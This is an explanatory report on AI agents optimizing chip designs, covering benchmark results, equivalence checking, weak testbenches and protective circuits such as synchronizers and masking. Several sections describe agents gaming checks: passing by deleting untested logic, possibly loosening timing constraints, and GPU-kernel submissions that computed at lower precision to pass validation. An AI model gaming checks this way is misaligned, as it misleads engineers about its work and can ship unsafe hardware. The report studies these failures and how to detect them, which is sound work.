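Success fell further as the number of targets grew. Gemini 3 Flash met its targets in 25% of attempts at tasks with two measures and 12% at tasks with three. For Gemma, the rates were 17% and 5%.

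Qwen3.5-122B achieved the 20.00% success rate with ORFS-Agent, a program that uses the results of earlier runs to choose promising settings for the next ones. Qwen only had to decide which settings to vary and over what range. Without the program, Qwen succeeded 4.00% of the time. Gemma's rate fell from 11.00% to 1.25% with the same program, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of settings to search. A systematic search seems to help with conflicting targets only if the model chooses suitable settings and ranges.

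A second attempt helped more consistently. In a separate test, Gemma wrote down lessons from a first attempt, then started again from the original files. This raised its success rate to 74.85% with one target and 21.00% with several, using twice as many tool calls in total.

Liu and colleagues also report that three agents had success rates between 8% and 20% on the few clock-speed tasks that tool settings alone cannot solve. As in TicTacBench, agents had the most difficulty when they had to change the circuit's structure.

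### Damaging one measure to improve another

Some models reached one target by breaking another. POSTEDA-BENCH's score for partial progress shows this because it can become negative. A measure that starts outside its target scores the share of the gap that the agent has closed, up to 1. A measure that starts within its limit scores 1 if it stays there. If it ends above the limit, it scores:

score = 1 − (final value − starting value) / (limit − starting value)

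Suppose an agent has to reduce the clock period from 212 to 210 picoseconds while keeping power, which starts at 90 milliwatts, below 100 milliwatts. The agent reaches 210 picoseconds, but power rises to 120 milliwatts. The clock period scores 1 and power scores 1 − 30/10 = −2, so the average is −0.5, or −50%.

Qwen3.5-27B averaged −39.34% on the tasks with several targets and never met all the targets. Gemma averaged −15.90% when it worked with ORFS-Agent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models knew what the settings did but failed to balance their effects.

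The size of a negative score depends partly on how close the measure was to its limit at the start. If the limit is 100 milliwatts and power rises to 101, a 1% overrun, the score is −0.1 if power started at 90 and −1 if it started at 99. The negative averages therefore show that agents broke limits, but not by how much.

### What POSTEDA-BENCH's functional check covers

The simulation compares the original and modified RTL only on prepared inputs, so it can miss differences in behaviour that those inputs don't trigger. Liu and colleagues call it a sanity check rather than formal verification. They chose it because a strict equivalence check would reject legitimate pipelining.

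The benchmark typically skips the check for processor cores such as ibex, because they use SystemVerilog features that its simulator does not support. The checking program returns the same code for a skipped design as for one that passes, so an agent could break a processor core and still succeed. Liu and colleagues do disclose which tasks have no check. The risk of an undetected break is smaller in tasks that need only new tool settings, because changing the settings should not change what the circuit computes.

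Agents may also edit the timing constraints, so some successes on clock speed could come from a more lenient constraint file.

### A processor from a 219-word document

The benchmarks limit agents to a few tool runs on existing designs, but Verkor, a start-up, gave its agent system much more freedom. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the system designed a simple processor, VerCore, from a 219-word requirements document. The system wrote the RTL and tests, compared the processor's behaviour with a reference simulator, and used OpenROAD to produce a finished layout. This took 12 hours without human help.

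The document specified a 1.6 GHz clock, and the finished design met its timing at 1.48 GHz. Its clock period is about 0.68 nanoseconds instead of 0.63, which is 8% too long. Verkor stopped the run after it had used a set number of tokens, so the system might have come closer with more time. The result would count as a failure under TicTacBench's rules.

Unlike TicTacBench's agents, the system could use timing results from after place and route to revise its design. It also took several versions of the processor to layout, including one that lost one clock cycle after a branch instruction and another that lost two. Losing only one cycle requires more logic on the slowest path, which might have reduced the clock speed too much, but the layouts showed that it did not.

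The models still made basic mistakes about timing. One concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the critical path, as if Verilog were software that runs line by line. When the design missed its timing, the system first tried to deepen the pipeline without looking for a simpler cause. Krishna and colleagues report that such errors were eventually corrected using real timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens.

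The requirements also limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction to 1.5. Without this one-sentence requirement, the system sometimes produced a processor that wasted significantly more cycles on branches, as can happen when a score leaves out cycle counts. Including it in the specification was enough to prevent the problem.

Nobody had manufactured VerCore when it appeared. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that VerCore's tests were simulations and that its layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. In July, Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that a version on an FPGA, a type of programmable chip, was fully operational. This is evidence that the logic works, but it does not confirm the 1.48 GHz clock speed, because an FPGA has different cells and wires from the ASAP7 layout.

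### Later designs with newer models

A few months later, Verkor rebuilt the system around models released in April 2026. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents four more designs and reports that the system can handle tasks 80 times as large as before. The biggest design, a language-model accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units, took about 80 hours and reached its target of 125 MHz on an FPGA.

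For another design, a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, the user first asked for 500 MHz and later for 800 MHz on a different FPGA. The system reached 896 MHz, partly by trying many combinations of synthesis and layout settings and learning which worked best.

The third design encrypts data and runs at 3.2 GHz in the ASAP7 process. That speed is for the typical corner, not a slow one, so a manufactured chip would need a lower speed or more margin. The agent was also told that latency, power and area did not matter, so it had only one physical target. Having a single target was also the easier case in POSTEDA-BENCH.

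Verification and timing closure used the most tokens. Krishna and colleagues also found that the system sometimes proposed complicated RTL changes when a small fix to a layout script would have been enough, and sometimes set its clock target too high. They name human review as the main bottleneck and advise designers to set power, performance and area limits before the work starts.

These are a company's results for designs it selected to present. They show that an agent system can reach demanding clock targets on some projects, but they include no success rate to compare with the benchmarks.

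### What vendors measure

Companies that sell design agents advertise much larger gains. Tom's Hardware collected their claims and found that the figures come from the companies or their customers and compare different things.

| Company | Claimed gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One round of RTL validation, from five weeks to under a day |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster | Time to validated RTL, compared with its own workflow without agents |
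| Synopsys | 2 times faster, up to 5 in some cases | Specification to verified RTL, compared with four to six months of a team's work |
| Altera | About 10 times less effort in some areas | Verification with Cadence's agents |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% more productive | Writing RTL with Synopsys's agents |

These figures all measure time or effort, not slack, area or power. A company could validate its RTL 50 times faster and still have a circuit that misses its clock target after layout. The claims and the benchmark results can therefore both be accurate.

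The gains also differ widely across Synopsys's own announcements. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports that the "30% productivity boost" in a Synopsys release is the top of the range Fujitsu reported. A 50-fold gain came from work with Nvidia two months earlier. Intel, MediaTek and Samsung endorsed the new agents but gave no concrete results.

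Vendors have published fewer figures for the back end, where a design meets or misses its physical targets. Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that its implementation agents improve timing, power and area, but the articles give no numbers. One customer, AheadComputing, reported less manual work between RTL and sign-off but did not say how much less.

Progress on power, performance, area and timing is harder to measure than functional correctness. A functional test passes or fails within minutes, while a layout run can take days and may improve timing but increase power use. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that AI had reduced the work of adapting a cell library for a new GPU from ten months for eight engineers to one night, but that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a whole GPU.

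### Models released since these trials

Both benchmarks tested models that are now out of date. The newest in TicTacBench included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and POSTEDA-BENCH used older ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 are considerably stronger and would probably complete more of the tasks, so 53.3% and 20.00% likely understate what current agents can do.

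Better models may not remove every difficulty. In the test of area predictions described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still often failed to identify the smallest version of a circuit by reading the code. Research on chip design also tends to use cheaper models. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the default model for every method in their November 2026 comparison of optimization methods.

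Claude Fable 5.2 has done well at the related task of designing circuit boards, which connect finished chips and other parts with copper tracks. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the model designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that all three prototypes worked without corrections to their circuits. The models Anthropic tested a year earlier could not reliably lay out a board.

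According to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, Fable 5.2 scored 69% on a test of placing parts and drawing connections, compared with 25% for Fable 5. The test came from Diode Computers, which has a commercial relationship with Anthropic. Diode also built the prototypes, which have not yet gone through electrical validation or certification. The trial suggests that newer models reason better about physical layout, but it did not require them to meet timing targets inside a chip.

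## Saving area, delay or power by removing functions the tests do not exercise

If the functional tests never exercise some of a circuit's logic, an agent can delete that logic and still pass every test. The deletion can reduce area, power and delay all at once. These savings are physically real, unlike a gain from edited timing constraints, but the circuit no longer does everything its specification requires.

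### An adder that loses its overflow handling

Suppose a circuit in an audio device adds signed 8-bit numbers, which range from −128 to 127. The sum of 100 and 100 is 200, which does not fit, so an ordinary 8-bit adder would output −56. A listener would hear that jump as a click. The specification therefore requires saturation, which means totals above 127 become 127 and totals below −128 become −128.

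Saturation needs an overflow detector and eight one-bit selectors after the adder. The table uses the invented cell figures from the earlier shared-adder example, plus an overflow detector with an area of 6 square micrometres and a delay of 0.1 nanoseconds.

| | With saturation | Without saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight one-bit adders (µm²) | 40 | 40 |
| Overflow detector (µm²) | 6 | 0 |
| Eight selectors (µm²) | 16 | 0 |
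| Total area (µm²) | 62 | 40 |
| Longest delay (ns) | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Deleting the saturation logic cuts area by 35% and delay by 18%, so their product falls by 47%. Power also falls, because fewer cells switch and leak.

If the testbench uses only numbers between −60 and 60, no sum goes beyond ±120, so both versions pass every test. A quarter of all input pairs overflow, so ten random pairs from the full range would expose the deletion about 94% of the time.

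Random tests are much less useful for rarer cases. A signed 32-bit divider needs a rule for dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1, because the true answer is one more than the largest number it can output. Only one of about 18 billion billion input pairs triggers that rule, so a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it. Rarely used instructions and logic that protects against hardware faults are similarly easy to miss. *ARES* (2026) describes an agent system that optimizes RTL. The system tests each new version with 10,000 random inputs but also requires a formal proof of equivalence, because random inputs cannot exercise every structure.

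An agent can make such a deletion without intending to cheat. If the tests are its only description of correct behaviour, the saturation logic looks redundant. It may in fact be redundant, for example if the neighbouring circuit never sends a number outside ±60. Removing it would then be a good optimization, but the agent would need the specification to know the logic was unnecessary.

Yu and colleagues warned that HORIZON's agents could tailor their RTL to the visible tests. Scoring designs on area or power adds an incentive to leave out functions that those tests do not exercise.

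Agents that optimize programs for graphics processors have made a similar trade. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), 6.4% of submissions calculated with lower precision than the task required, then converted the results back to the original format to pass validation. The benchmark needed additional checks to reject them.

### Measuring what a testbench misses

Mutation testing shows how many faults a testbench can overlook. A program makes many copies of a correct design, puts one small fault in each copy, and runs the testbench on all of them. Engineers call the faulty copies mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test:

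mutation score = mutants caught / mutants tested

Four possible mutants of the saturating adder show what the score depends on:

- One inverts every bit of the output. Almost any test catches it.
- One swaps the two limits, so that a total of 200 becomes −128. Only a test with an overflow catches it.
- One fixes the overflow signal at 0, which has the same effect as deleting the saturation logic. Again, only a test with an overflow catches it.
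- One changes the condition "total > 127" to "total ≥ 127". No test can catch it, because a total of exactly 127 produces 127 either way.

A testbench limited to numbers between −60 and 60 would catch only the inverted output and score 25%. An engineer could also use the two mutants that need an overflow to be detected to work out which tests to add.

The mutant with the changed condition behaves exactly like the original, which makes it an equivalent mutant. Equivalent mutants lower the score even when the tests are perfect. *AssertLLM2* (2026), a benchmark for generating formal properties, uses a commercial formal tool to remove equivalent mutants from its set of faulty designs.

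A high mutation score does not guarantee that the tests would catch a removed function. *BugGen 2.0* (2026) notes that traditional tools apply predefined changes to the code and capture little of what the design means. Mutation testing also cannot reveal a function missing from the reference design, because there is no code for it to change.

### GateTruth's audit of RTLLM

GateTruth used mutation testing to audit RTLLM v2.0, the benchmark on which VeriAgent, COEVO and *Alpha-RTL* reported their gains in area, delay or power. Each of the benchmark's 50 designs comes with a reference circuit and a testbench. GateTruth first ran every testbench on its unmodified reference circuit, and 46 passed. Of the four designs that failed, two used language features that the simulator did not support, one had a testbench that sampled the clock at the moment it changed, and one was a divider whose reference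 circuit gave wrong answers, even for 123 divided by 123.

The audit produced 775 mutants of the 46 working designs, and the testbenches caught 440 of them, or 56.8%. The median share caught per design was higher, at 74.0%, because the designs with the most mutants tended to have the weakest tests.

| Mutation score | Designs |
|---|---|
| 0–24% | 6 |
| 25–49% | 5 |
| 50–74% | 12 |
| 75–94% | 10 |
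| 95–99% | 0 |
| 100% | 13 |

Bhadra set 95% as the minimum score for an adequate testbench, and 33 of the 46 designs (72%) fell short. The median score was 100% for the third of the designs with the fewest mutants and 61.4% for the third with the most, so designs with few mutants did not cause this result.

Three testbenches caught no mutants. The one for an 8-bit adder had only one mutant to catch, but that mutant inverted the sum, and Bhadra concludes that a testbench that passes it is not checking the sum. The testbench for a square-wave generator missed all six of its mutants, including two with an inverted output. The third, for a signal-edge detector, missed ten mutants that were all of one type, in which a register keeps its old value, so its score of zero is evidence of one specific gap rather than general failure.

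The percentages depend on which faults the program inserts. In 47% of the mutants, a register keeps its old value. The testbenches missed 80% of the faults that changed a bitwise operation but only 12% of one common type of fault that inverts an output. Bhadra did not remove equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original design and so cannot be caught, so the testbenches may be somewhat better than their scores suggest. Mutants that timed out counted as missed, and without that rule one more design would have passed the threshold.

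*Alpha-RTL* reports some of its largest savings on the three designs whose tests caught nothing, and it checks the function of these designs only with RTLLM's testbenches. Its area-delay-power product is 1.4% of the reference's for the adder, 8.6% for the edge detector and 10.8% for the square-wave generator. Three earlier systems in the same comparison reduced the product by less than 10% on each of these designs.

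The overlap is a reason to check those circuits, but it does not show that they lost any function. The delay-reporting fault mentioned earlier might explain some of the savings, and *Alpha-RTL* reports very low ratios even for designs whose tests caught some faults. An equivalence check against the reference designs would show whether the circuits lost any function.

Testbenches outside RTLLM can be weak too. *VeriBugBench* (2026) applied 7,358 mutants to existing hardware projects, and the projects' own testbenches exposed 2,256 of them, about 31%. Adding tests written by a language model raised this to 35%.

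Bhadra could not audit NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark because mutation testing needs a correct design to start from, and the benchmark's public version leaves out the reference solutions. NVIDIA withholds them to keep them out of models' training data.

### GateTruth's own testbenches

GateTruth also has 60 RTL-writing tasks of its own, which AI assistants largely drafted and Bhadra reviewed. An early version of the study reported that all 60 testbenches caught at least 95% of mutants, but after two corrections, the number of testbenches that did so is 46.

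The first error was excluding mutants from 12 tasks because Bhadra had reasoned by hand that they were equivalent, meaning that no test could catch them. When Bhadra later ran 72 of these mutants, the existing tests caught 36, so those 36 were not equivalent. Some of the others may be, but there is no proof. Removing the exclusions reduced the number of passing testbenches to 49.

The second error was that the count of caught mutants included faulty designs that did not compile and some that only a formal check had detected, although the score was supposed to measure the simulation tests. Correcting this left 46 passing testbenches. The other 14 scored between 75.0% and 94.4%, and the lowest score was for an I2C communication circuit.

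Ten of GateTruth's 60 testbenches were revised to try to reach the 95% threshold, and seven of them still fall short. Before the revisions, the ten had a median score of 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74.0%. Comparing the two benchmarks' final scores therefore favors GateTruth, because its tests came from a project that already had the 95% target, which RTLLM's creators never had.

### Proving that two designs agree

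Equivalence checking can detect a deleted function even if no test exercises it. For combinational logic, the tool gives both designs the same inputs and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which produces 1 if they differ. A program called a SAT solver then searches for inputs that make any of these gates produce 1. For the saturating adder and its shortened version, it might return 100 and 100, which the saturating adder sums to 127 and the shortened version to −56. If the solver proves that no such inputs exist, the designs agree on all 65,536 input pairs.

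*Alpha-RTL* claims functional equivalence for its rewrite of the C910 unit after running about 1,050 tests. The unit has two 24-bit inputs and a one-bit mode setting, so the tests cover a tiny fraction of the 2⁴⁹ (about 563 trillion) possible inputs. A combinational equivalence check could prove equivalence for all of them, and it would suit this unit, which contains no registers.

Early language models often failed such checks. *LongRTL* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewrites of 14 designs of up to 638 lines, using simulation and combinational equivalence checking. RTLRewriter produced equivalent versions of seven designs, GPT-4o and RTLCoder of six each, and Gemini of five. None of the four succeeded on a design longer than 200 lines. The paper's new system, which also uses GPT-4o but first splits a design into smaller parts, produced equivalent versions of all 14.

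Ye and colleagues give no area, delay or power figures for the rewrites that failed, so a broken circuit could not improve a method's average. They also do not classify the errors, so it is unclear how many rewrites lost a function and how many had other bugs.

### Circuits with registers

A circuit with registers can give different outputs for the same input, depending on what it has stored. If two versions have matching registers, the tool can compare the logic feeding each pair of registers separately, which is again a combinational problem. An edit that moves registers breaks this pairing. For example, the original might store two bits, a and b, and compute a AND b afterward, while a retimed version might compute the AND first and store only its result, c. The tool then has to prove that c always equals a AND b.

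Sequential equivalence checking handles such cases by trying to prove that both designs produce the same outputs in every cycle, for every possible sequence of inputs. This is generally much harder than combinational equivalence checking. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) describes the combinational problem as coNP-complete and the general sequential problem as PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is a harder class. One set of input values can demonstrate a combinational difference, but a sequential difference may appear only after a very long series of inputs, because each extra flip-flop doubles the number of possible states. Checking a design that only underwent retiming is probably easier than the general problem.

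Many tools therefore consider only a limited number of cycles. They might compare the first 30 cycles after a reset, or use induction, which assumes that the designs have agreed for a number of cycles and tries to prove that they also agree in the next one. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for writing RTL, uses an inductive check limited to 30 cycles and warns that this check may miss bugs that need a longer sequence. The check also assumes that both designs start from comparable states.

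Suppose a circuit contains a timer that raises an output after 1,000 cycles, and an agent deletes the timer. A comparison of the first 30 cycles after a reset would find no difference, because the output is 0 in both versions. Extending the comparison to 1,000 cycles would expose the deletion, but the proof could take far longer.

Despite these limits, a sequential check gives an optimizing agent much less room to remove functions than a testbench alone. The clock-gating system from Chang and colleagues runs the check before it measures power. If the check fails, the agent receives the error messages and must revise its code. The system discards an agent's changes if it doesn't produce an acceptable version within ten attempts. Zhou and colleagues also include an equivalence check in CLOSER-Bench's hidden evaluation to catch optimizations that change the logic.

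### Allowing a stated delay

A strict sequential check and a testbench that expects each result in a fixed cycle both reject an added pipeline stage. The agent then has to speed up the design without changing the latency, which may be impossible.

If the specification permits k extra cycles, the tool can delay the original design's outputs by k cycles before comparing them. It then has to prove, for every cycle t:

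new output(t + k) = original output(t)

With k = 1, an adder with one extra pipeline stage passes. If the adder has also lost its saturation logic, it fails, because it outputs −56 where the original outputs 127, and the two values differ however the tool aligns them. Wang and colleagues use this kind of check in TicTacBench. The simulation-based check in POSTEDA-BENCH, from Liu and colleagues, could miss the deletion if its inputs never cause an overflow.

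A fixed shift does not work if the latency varies, as in a divider that finishes early for small numbers. *EquivFusion* (2026) describes transactional equivalence checking for such designs. This method compares the results of complete operations and ignores differences in the cycles between them. An engineer still has to define where an operation starts and ends, and set a separate limit on how long it may take.

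Adding a register inside a feedback loop can change what a circuit computes. Suppose a filter calculates each output as its current input plus half its previous output. A single input of 1, followed by zeros, produces 1, ½, ¼ and so on. If an agent adds a register inside the loop, the filter produces 1, 0, ½, 0, ¼ and so on. No shift can align the two sequences, so a check is right to reject the change.

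### GateTruth's agent trial

Bhadra also tested whether agents can improve working designs under these kinds of checks. Seven models each attempted eight tasks once. The agents could edit the design file and run simulation, synthesis and timing analysis, but were not allowed to change the tests or timing constraints. Three tasks required a proof of equivalence with the original design, and the other five relied on hidden tests.

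| Objective | Main check on function | Models that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a multiply-accumulate unit | Equivalence proof | None |
| Speed up a multiplier | Equivalence proof | None |
| Reduce the power of a filter with feedback | Equivalence proof | None |
| Reduce the area of another filter by at least 30% | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Remove an unintended latch (a storage element) | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
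| Make a queue safe between two clocks | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Make an arbiter share access fairly | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Handle partial writes on a bus | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting five of the eight objectives. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick met none. An equivalence check against the original would not work for the last four tasks in the table, because their purpose was to change how the circuit behaves.

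No model met any of the three objectives that required a proof. Bhadra cautions that those objectives may not be achievable, since they have no reference solution. Several designs passed the equivalence check but missed the physical target. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, produced an equivalent multiply-accumulate unit that was 0.585 nanoseconds too slow. An extra pipeline stage might have fixed the timing, but it would have made the design fail the equivalence check.

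GateTruth's check is also stricter than the task requires. It has to match points in the old design to points in the new one, so it can fail to prove two versions equivalent if the agent has renamed many registers. It cannot handle retiming either, so it would probably have rejected GPT-5.4's multiplier repair in TicTacBench.

Four designs hit the check's 60-second limit. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two of them, one for each speed task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 each wrote one for the multiplier. Multipliers are known to be hard for equivalence checkers. The evaluation did not measure timing after a timeout, so one of these designs might have met its objective.

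A fault in the test setup probably lowered the scores too. The agents did not receive a list of the available files and had to guess their names. In 38 of the 56 runs, the agent never managed to read a file. Bhadra has since fixed the fault but has not repeated the trial.

The area task shows the opposite risk, that a check is too weak. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the filter's area to 55.3% of the original and its power to 36.9%, while its slack fell by 1.555 nanoseconds. Bhadra acknowledges that this task should have had an equivalence check. The task's hidden tests come from a filter task whose testbench met the 95% threshold, so they would probably catch a major deletion but could miss a smaller one. There is no evidence that the model removed a function, but the trial did not save the agents' finished designs, so nobody can now check them for equivalence.

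## Giving up safety margin and protective circuits

An equivalence check catches a deleted function because the original and modified circuits give different outputs for some input. But some parts of a chip affect its outputs only when something goes wrong. Suppose a satellite controller has three copies of a circuit and a voter that outputs whatever at least two copies agree on. If radiation upsets one copy, the other two outvote it. Without a fault, all three agree, so a single copy gives the same outputs for every input. An agent that deleted two copies and the voter would save about two thirds of the area and power and pass every functional test. It could even pass a formal equivalence check.

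Several other features have the same problem. A usual PPA score counts what they cost and gives no credit for what they prevent.

| Feature | What it protects against | Why functional simulation rarely shows its absence | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronizer | Unstable values on signals that cross between clocks | Simulated flip-flops store a clean 0 or 1 | Clock-domain-crossing checker |
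| Full reset | An arbitrary state at power-up | Tests usually begin with a running clock and a tidy reset | Simulation or proof from arbitrary starting values |
| Error-correcting code | Flipped bits in memory | Simulated memory never flips a bit | Fault injection |
| Triplicated logic | A fault in one copy | The copies always agree | Fault injection on the netlist |
| Manufacturing-test circuits | Selling chips with defects | The simulated chip has no defects | Calculation of the share of defects the factory tests detect |
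| Side-channel countermeasures | Attackers who infer secrets from power use | Tests compare values, not power | Leakage analysis of the netlist |
| Spare timing margin | Slow chips, voltage dips and ageing | RTL simulation has no gate delays | Timing analysis at several corners with a required minimum slack |

Fault injection means forcing a wrong value somewhere in a simulated circuit and watching whether the circuit recovers.

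A 64-bit memory word needs eight extra bits for a code that corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. This makes the memory 12.5% larger, and the encoder and decoder add logic and delay. Triplicating a circuit takes more than three times the original area. If each copy independently fails with probability p during a task, the majority vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about 0.000003, which is more than 300 times lower, but a PPA report doesn't include this reduction.

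### Metastability

A flip-flop needs steady data around each clock edge. Static timing analysis can guarantee this when one clock drives both the sending and receiving registers, but a signal from an unrelated clock may change at any moment. If it changes too close to the edge, the voltage inside the flip-flop can hover between 0 and 1, a state called metastability. The flip-flop eventually settles to 0 or 1, but nobody can predict which, or exactly when. If two registers read its output before it settles, one may store a 0 and the other a 1.

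Such a signal therefore needs a synchronizer, which is two flip-flops in series that both run on the receiving clock. The first may become metastable, but it has almost certainly settled by the time the second reads it one cycle later. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) derives how often a synchronizer fails.

Metastability can start only if the data changes within a short window T_W around the clock edge. With a clock frequency f_C and data that changes f_D times per second, it starts at this rate:

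rate = T_W × f_C × f_D

For a 28-nanometre process, Ginosar estimates a window of 20 picoseconds. With a 1 GHz clock and data that changes every ten cycles, the first flip-flop becomes metastable two million times per second.

The chance that it is still metastable after a settling time S is e^(−S/τ), where τ is a property of the flip-flop, about 10 picoseconds here. Multiplying the two gives the failure rate, and its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF):

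MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W × f_C × f_D)

If the whole 1-nanosecond cycle is available for settling, the MTBF is e¹⁰⁰ / 2,000,000 seconds, or about 4 × 10²⁹ years.

Suppose an agent removes the second flip-flop to save area and a cycle of latency. The first one then feeds the circuit's logic directly, and the only settling time is the part of the clock cycle that the logic doesn't use. If the logic path takes 0.9 nanoseconds, S is 0.1 nanoseconds and the MTBF is e¹⁰ / 2,000,000 seconds, or 0.011 seconds, so the circuit would fail about 90 times per second.

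Keeping both flip-flops but putting delay between them has a similar effect.

| Settling time left (ns) | MTBF |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 × 10²⁹ years |
| 0.5 | 82 million years |
| 0.3 | 62 days |
| 0.2 | 4 minutes |

The settling time is the slack on the path between the two flip-flops. It is positive in every row, so a timing report would show no violations. A layout tool could reasonably place the two flip-flops far apart, and an agent could move logic between them to relieve a slow path elsewhere. Ginosar writes that overlooking the wire delay between the two flip-flops has made quite a few synchronizers fail.

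Some designs need more than two flip-flops. At a low supply voltage and high temperature, τ might be 100 picoseconds and the window 200 picoseconds. Even if the data changes only 1,000 times per second, the formula gives an MTBF of about two minutes with two flip-flops, 28 days with three and 1,700 years with four. If an agent removed the fourth flip-flop because it seemed unnecessary, the product would fail about once a month.

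### What simulation shows of a clock crossing

In an RTL simulation, a synchronizer only delays a signal. A testbench that tolerates different latencies would pass a design missing one of the synchronizer's flip-flops, and might record the signal's earlier arrival as an improvement.

Engineers can make the simulation more realistic by replacing each synchronizer with a block that randomly delays the signal by either k or k + 1 cycles. This exposes logic that depends on the exact arrival cycle, but the simulation still misses some errors. Ginosar describes a spacecraft that worked without problems through a year of tests before its power supply burned out in the laboratory. The design sent one incoming signal through two synchronizers in parallel. The two settled to different values, and the resulting inconsistent state switched on too many units at once. An agent could create the same fault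 if it duplicated a synchronizer because its output drives too many cells.

Signals with several bits need more than a synchronizer per bit, because some bits may arrive a cycle before others. A common solution is a queue written on one clock and read on the other. Each side keeps a counter in Gray code, in which only one bit changes at each step. An ordinary binary counter changes three bits when it goes from 3 (011) to 4 (100), so the other side could read any number from 0 to 7. Using binary counters throughout would save the conversion logic and pass any test in which all the bits arrive together.

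Clock-domain-crossing (CDC) checkers examine the structure of the circuit. They list every signal that passes from one clock domain to another and check whether it goes through a recognized synchronizer. A hardware language can also have a check for crossings built in. In *Arch* (2026), a language intended for AI use, each clock signal carries the name of its domain, and the compiler rejects a direct assignment from one domain to another.

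### Synthesis tools already remove redundancy

Synthesis tools can remove protective logic even without an agent, because they merge duplicates, including deliberate ones. Altera's *Remove Duplicate Registers logic option* describes a setting that deletes identical registers and is on by default, so designers who want duplicates have to turn it off. *Automated design flow for applying Triple Modular Redundancy in complex digital circuits* (Benites and Kastensmidt, 2018) reports that commercial tools tend to remove the added copies, or need extra constraints that make the fault-tolerant design less efficient. Its design flow avoids the problem by triplicating the netlist after synthesis.

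Optimization can also break a protection without deleting any of it. A chip's power use depends slightly on the values it processes, so an attacker who measures it over many encryptions may be able to work out the key. Masking defends against this by splitting each secret bit b into two shares, b₀ and b₁, with b = b₀ XOR b₁. Each share alone is random. To compute a AND b on shares, the circuit adds a fresh random bit z, and one of the two output shares is:

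c₀ = (a₀ AND b₀) XOR ((a₀ AND b₁) XOR z)

XOR gives the same result in any order, so an optimizer is free to combine the first two products before adding z:

(a₀ AND b₀) XOR (a₀ AND b₁) = a₀ AND (b₀ XOR b₁) = a₀ AND b

This needs one fewer AND gate. But it also creates a wire that carries the secret bit b whenever a₀ is 1, so the chip's power use again depends on the secret. Because the output is identical, an equivalence check would correctly approve the change.

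*Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) documents this kind of reordering in tools that translate C programs into RTL. The compiler regroups operations, which recombines the shares and removes the protection while the function stays correct. Masking is difficult even without such changes. *PoSyn* (2025) lists high overhead as a drawback and notes that glitches can undermine masking's assumption that the shares leak independently.

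### How designers protect the protections

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, shows how much work it takes to stop this. According to OpenTitan's *lowRISC Hardware Primitives*, designers build countermeasures from a fixed set of basic cells and give each instance a name that begins with `u_size_only_`. The synthesis script tells the tool to preserve every cell with that prefix, which by its name may still change size. Because each tool has its own syntax for this, the project supplies a small example design. An engineer synthesizes it first and checks the netlist:

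- The number of preserved cells of each type matches a published count.
- No test output has a constant value, which would mean the tool had simplified the logic behind it.
- Every buffer and flip-flop still drives something.

A script automates part of this, but OpenTitan still requires a person to inspect the final netlist.

The attribute also has to stay in effect through the later steps. Vogel's *[prim_xilinx] Replace KEEP with DONT_TOUCH attributes* describes replacing KEEP with DONT_TOUCH in OpenTitan's code for programmable chips, because KEEP does not force place and route to preserve the signal and DONT_TOUCH does. According to a comment in the masked encryption code, visible in OpenSecura's *[aes] Use prim_flop_en/buf primitives inside DOM S-Box*, without the proper cells "the result is likely insecure".

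These defences only guard against the tool removing logic. An agent with write access to the RTL could still replace a preserved cell with an ordinary operator, or delete the attribute because it blocks an optimization. The netlist would then have fewer preserved cells than expected, so comparing the count before and after each edit is an easy way to detect the change.

Counting the protective circuits is not enough for masking, because the order of operations also matters. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's pre-silicon security simulation and verification* describes simulation and formal tools that look for side-channel leakage and test the fault countermeasures before the chip is manufactured. Language models can weaken these protections, but they can also strengthen them. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) surveys systems that predict leakage from a netlist and write masked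 versions of the code, and others that make encryption take the same time regardless of the key.

### Reset and manufacturing tests

A missing or badly designed reset can be just as hard to see. NASA lost the science mission of its WIRE space telescope because of a mistake by human engineers. The telescope relied on frozen hydrogen for cooling, and lost it because small explosive devices fired as soon as their control box powered up. NASA traced the firing to the box's logic. The logic used a synchronous reset, which takes effect only at a clock edge, and the designers had not considered that the clock oscillator needs time to start. Until it started, the circuit was in an unpredictable state, which lasted long enough to fire the devices.

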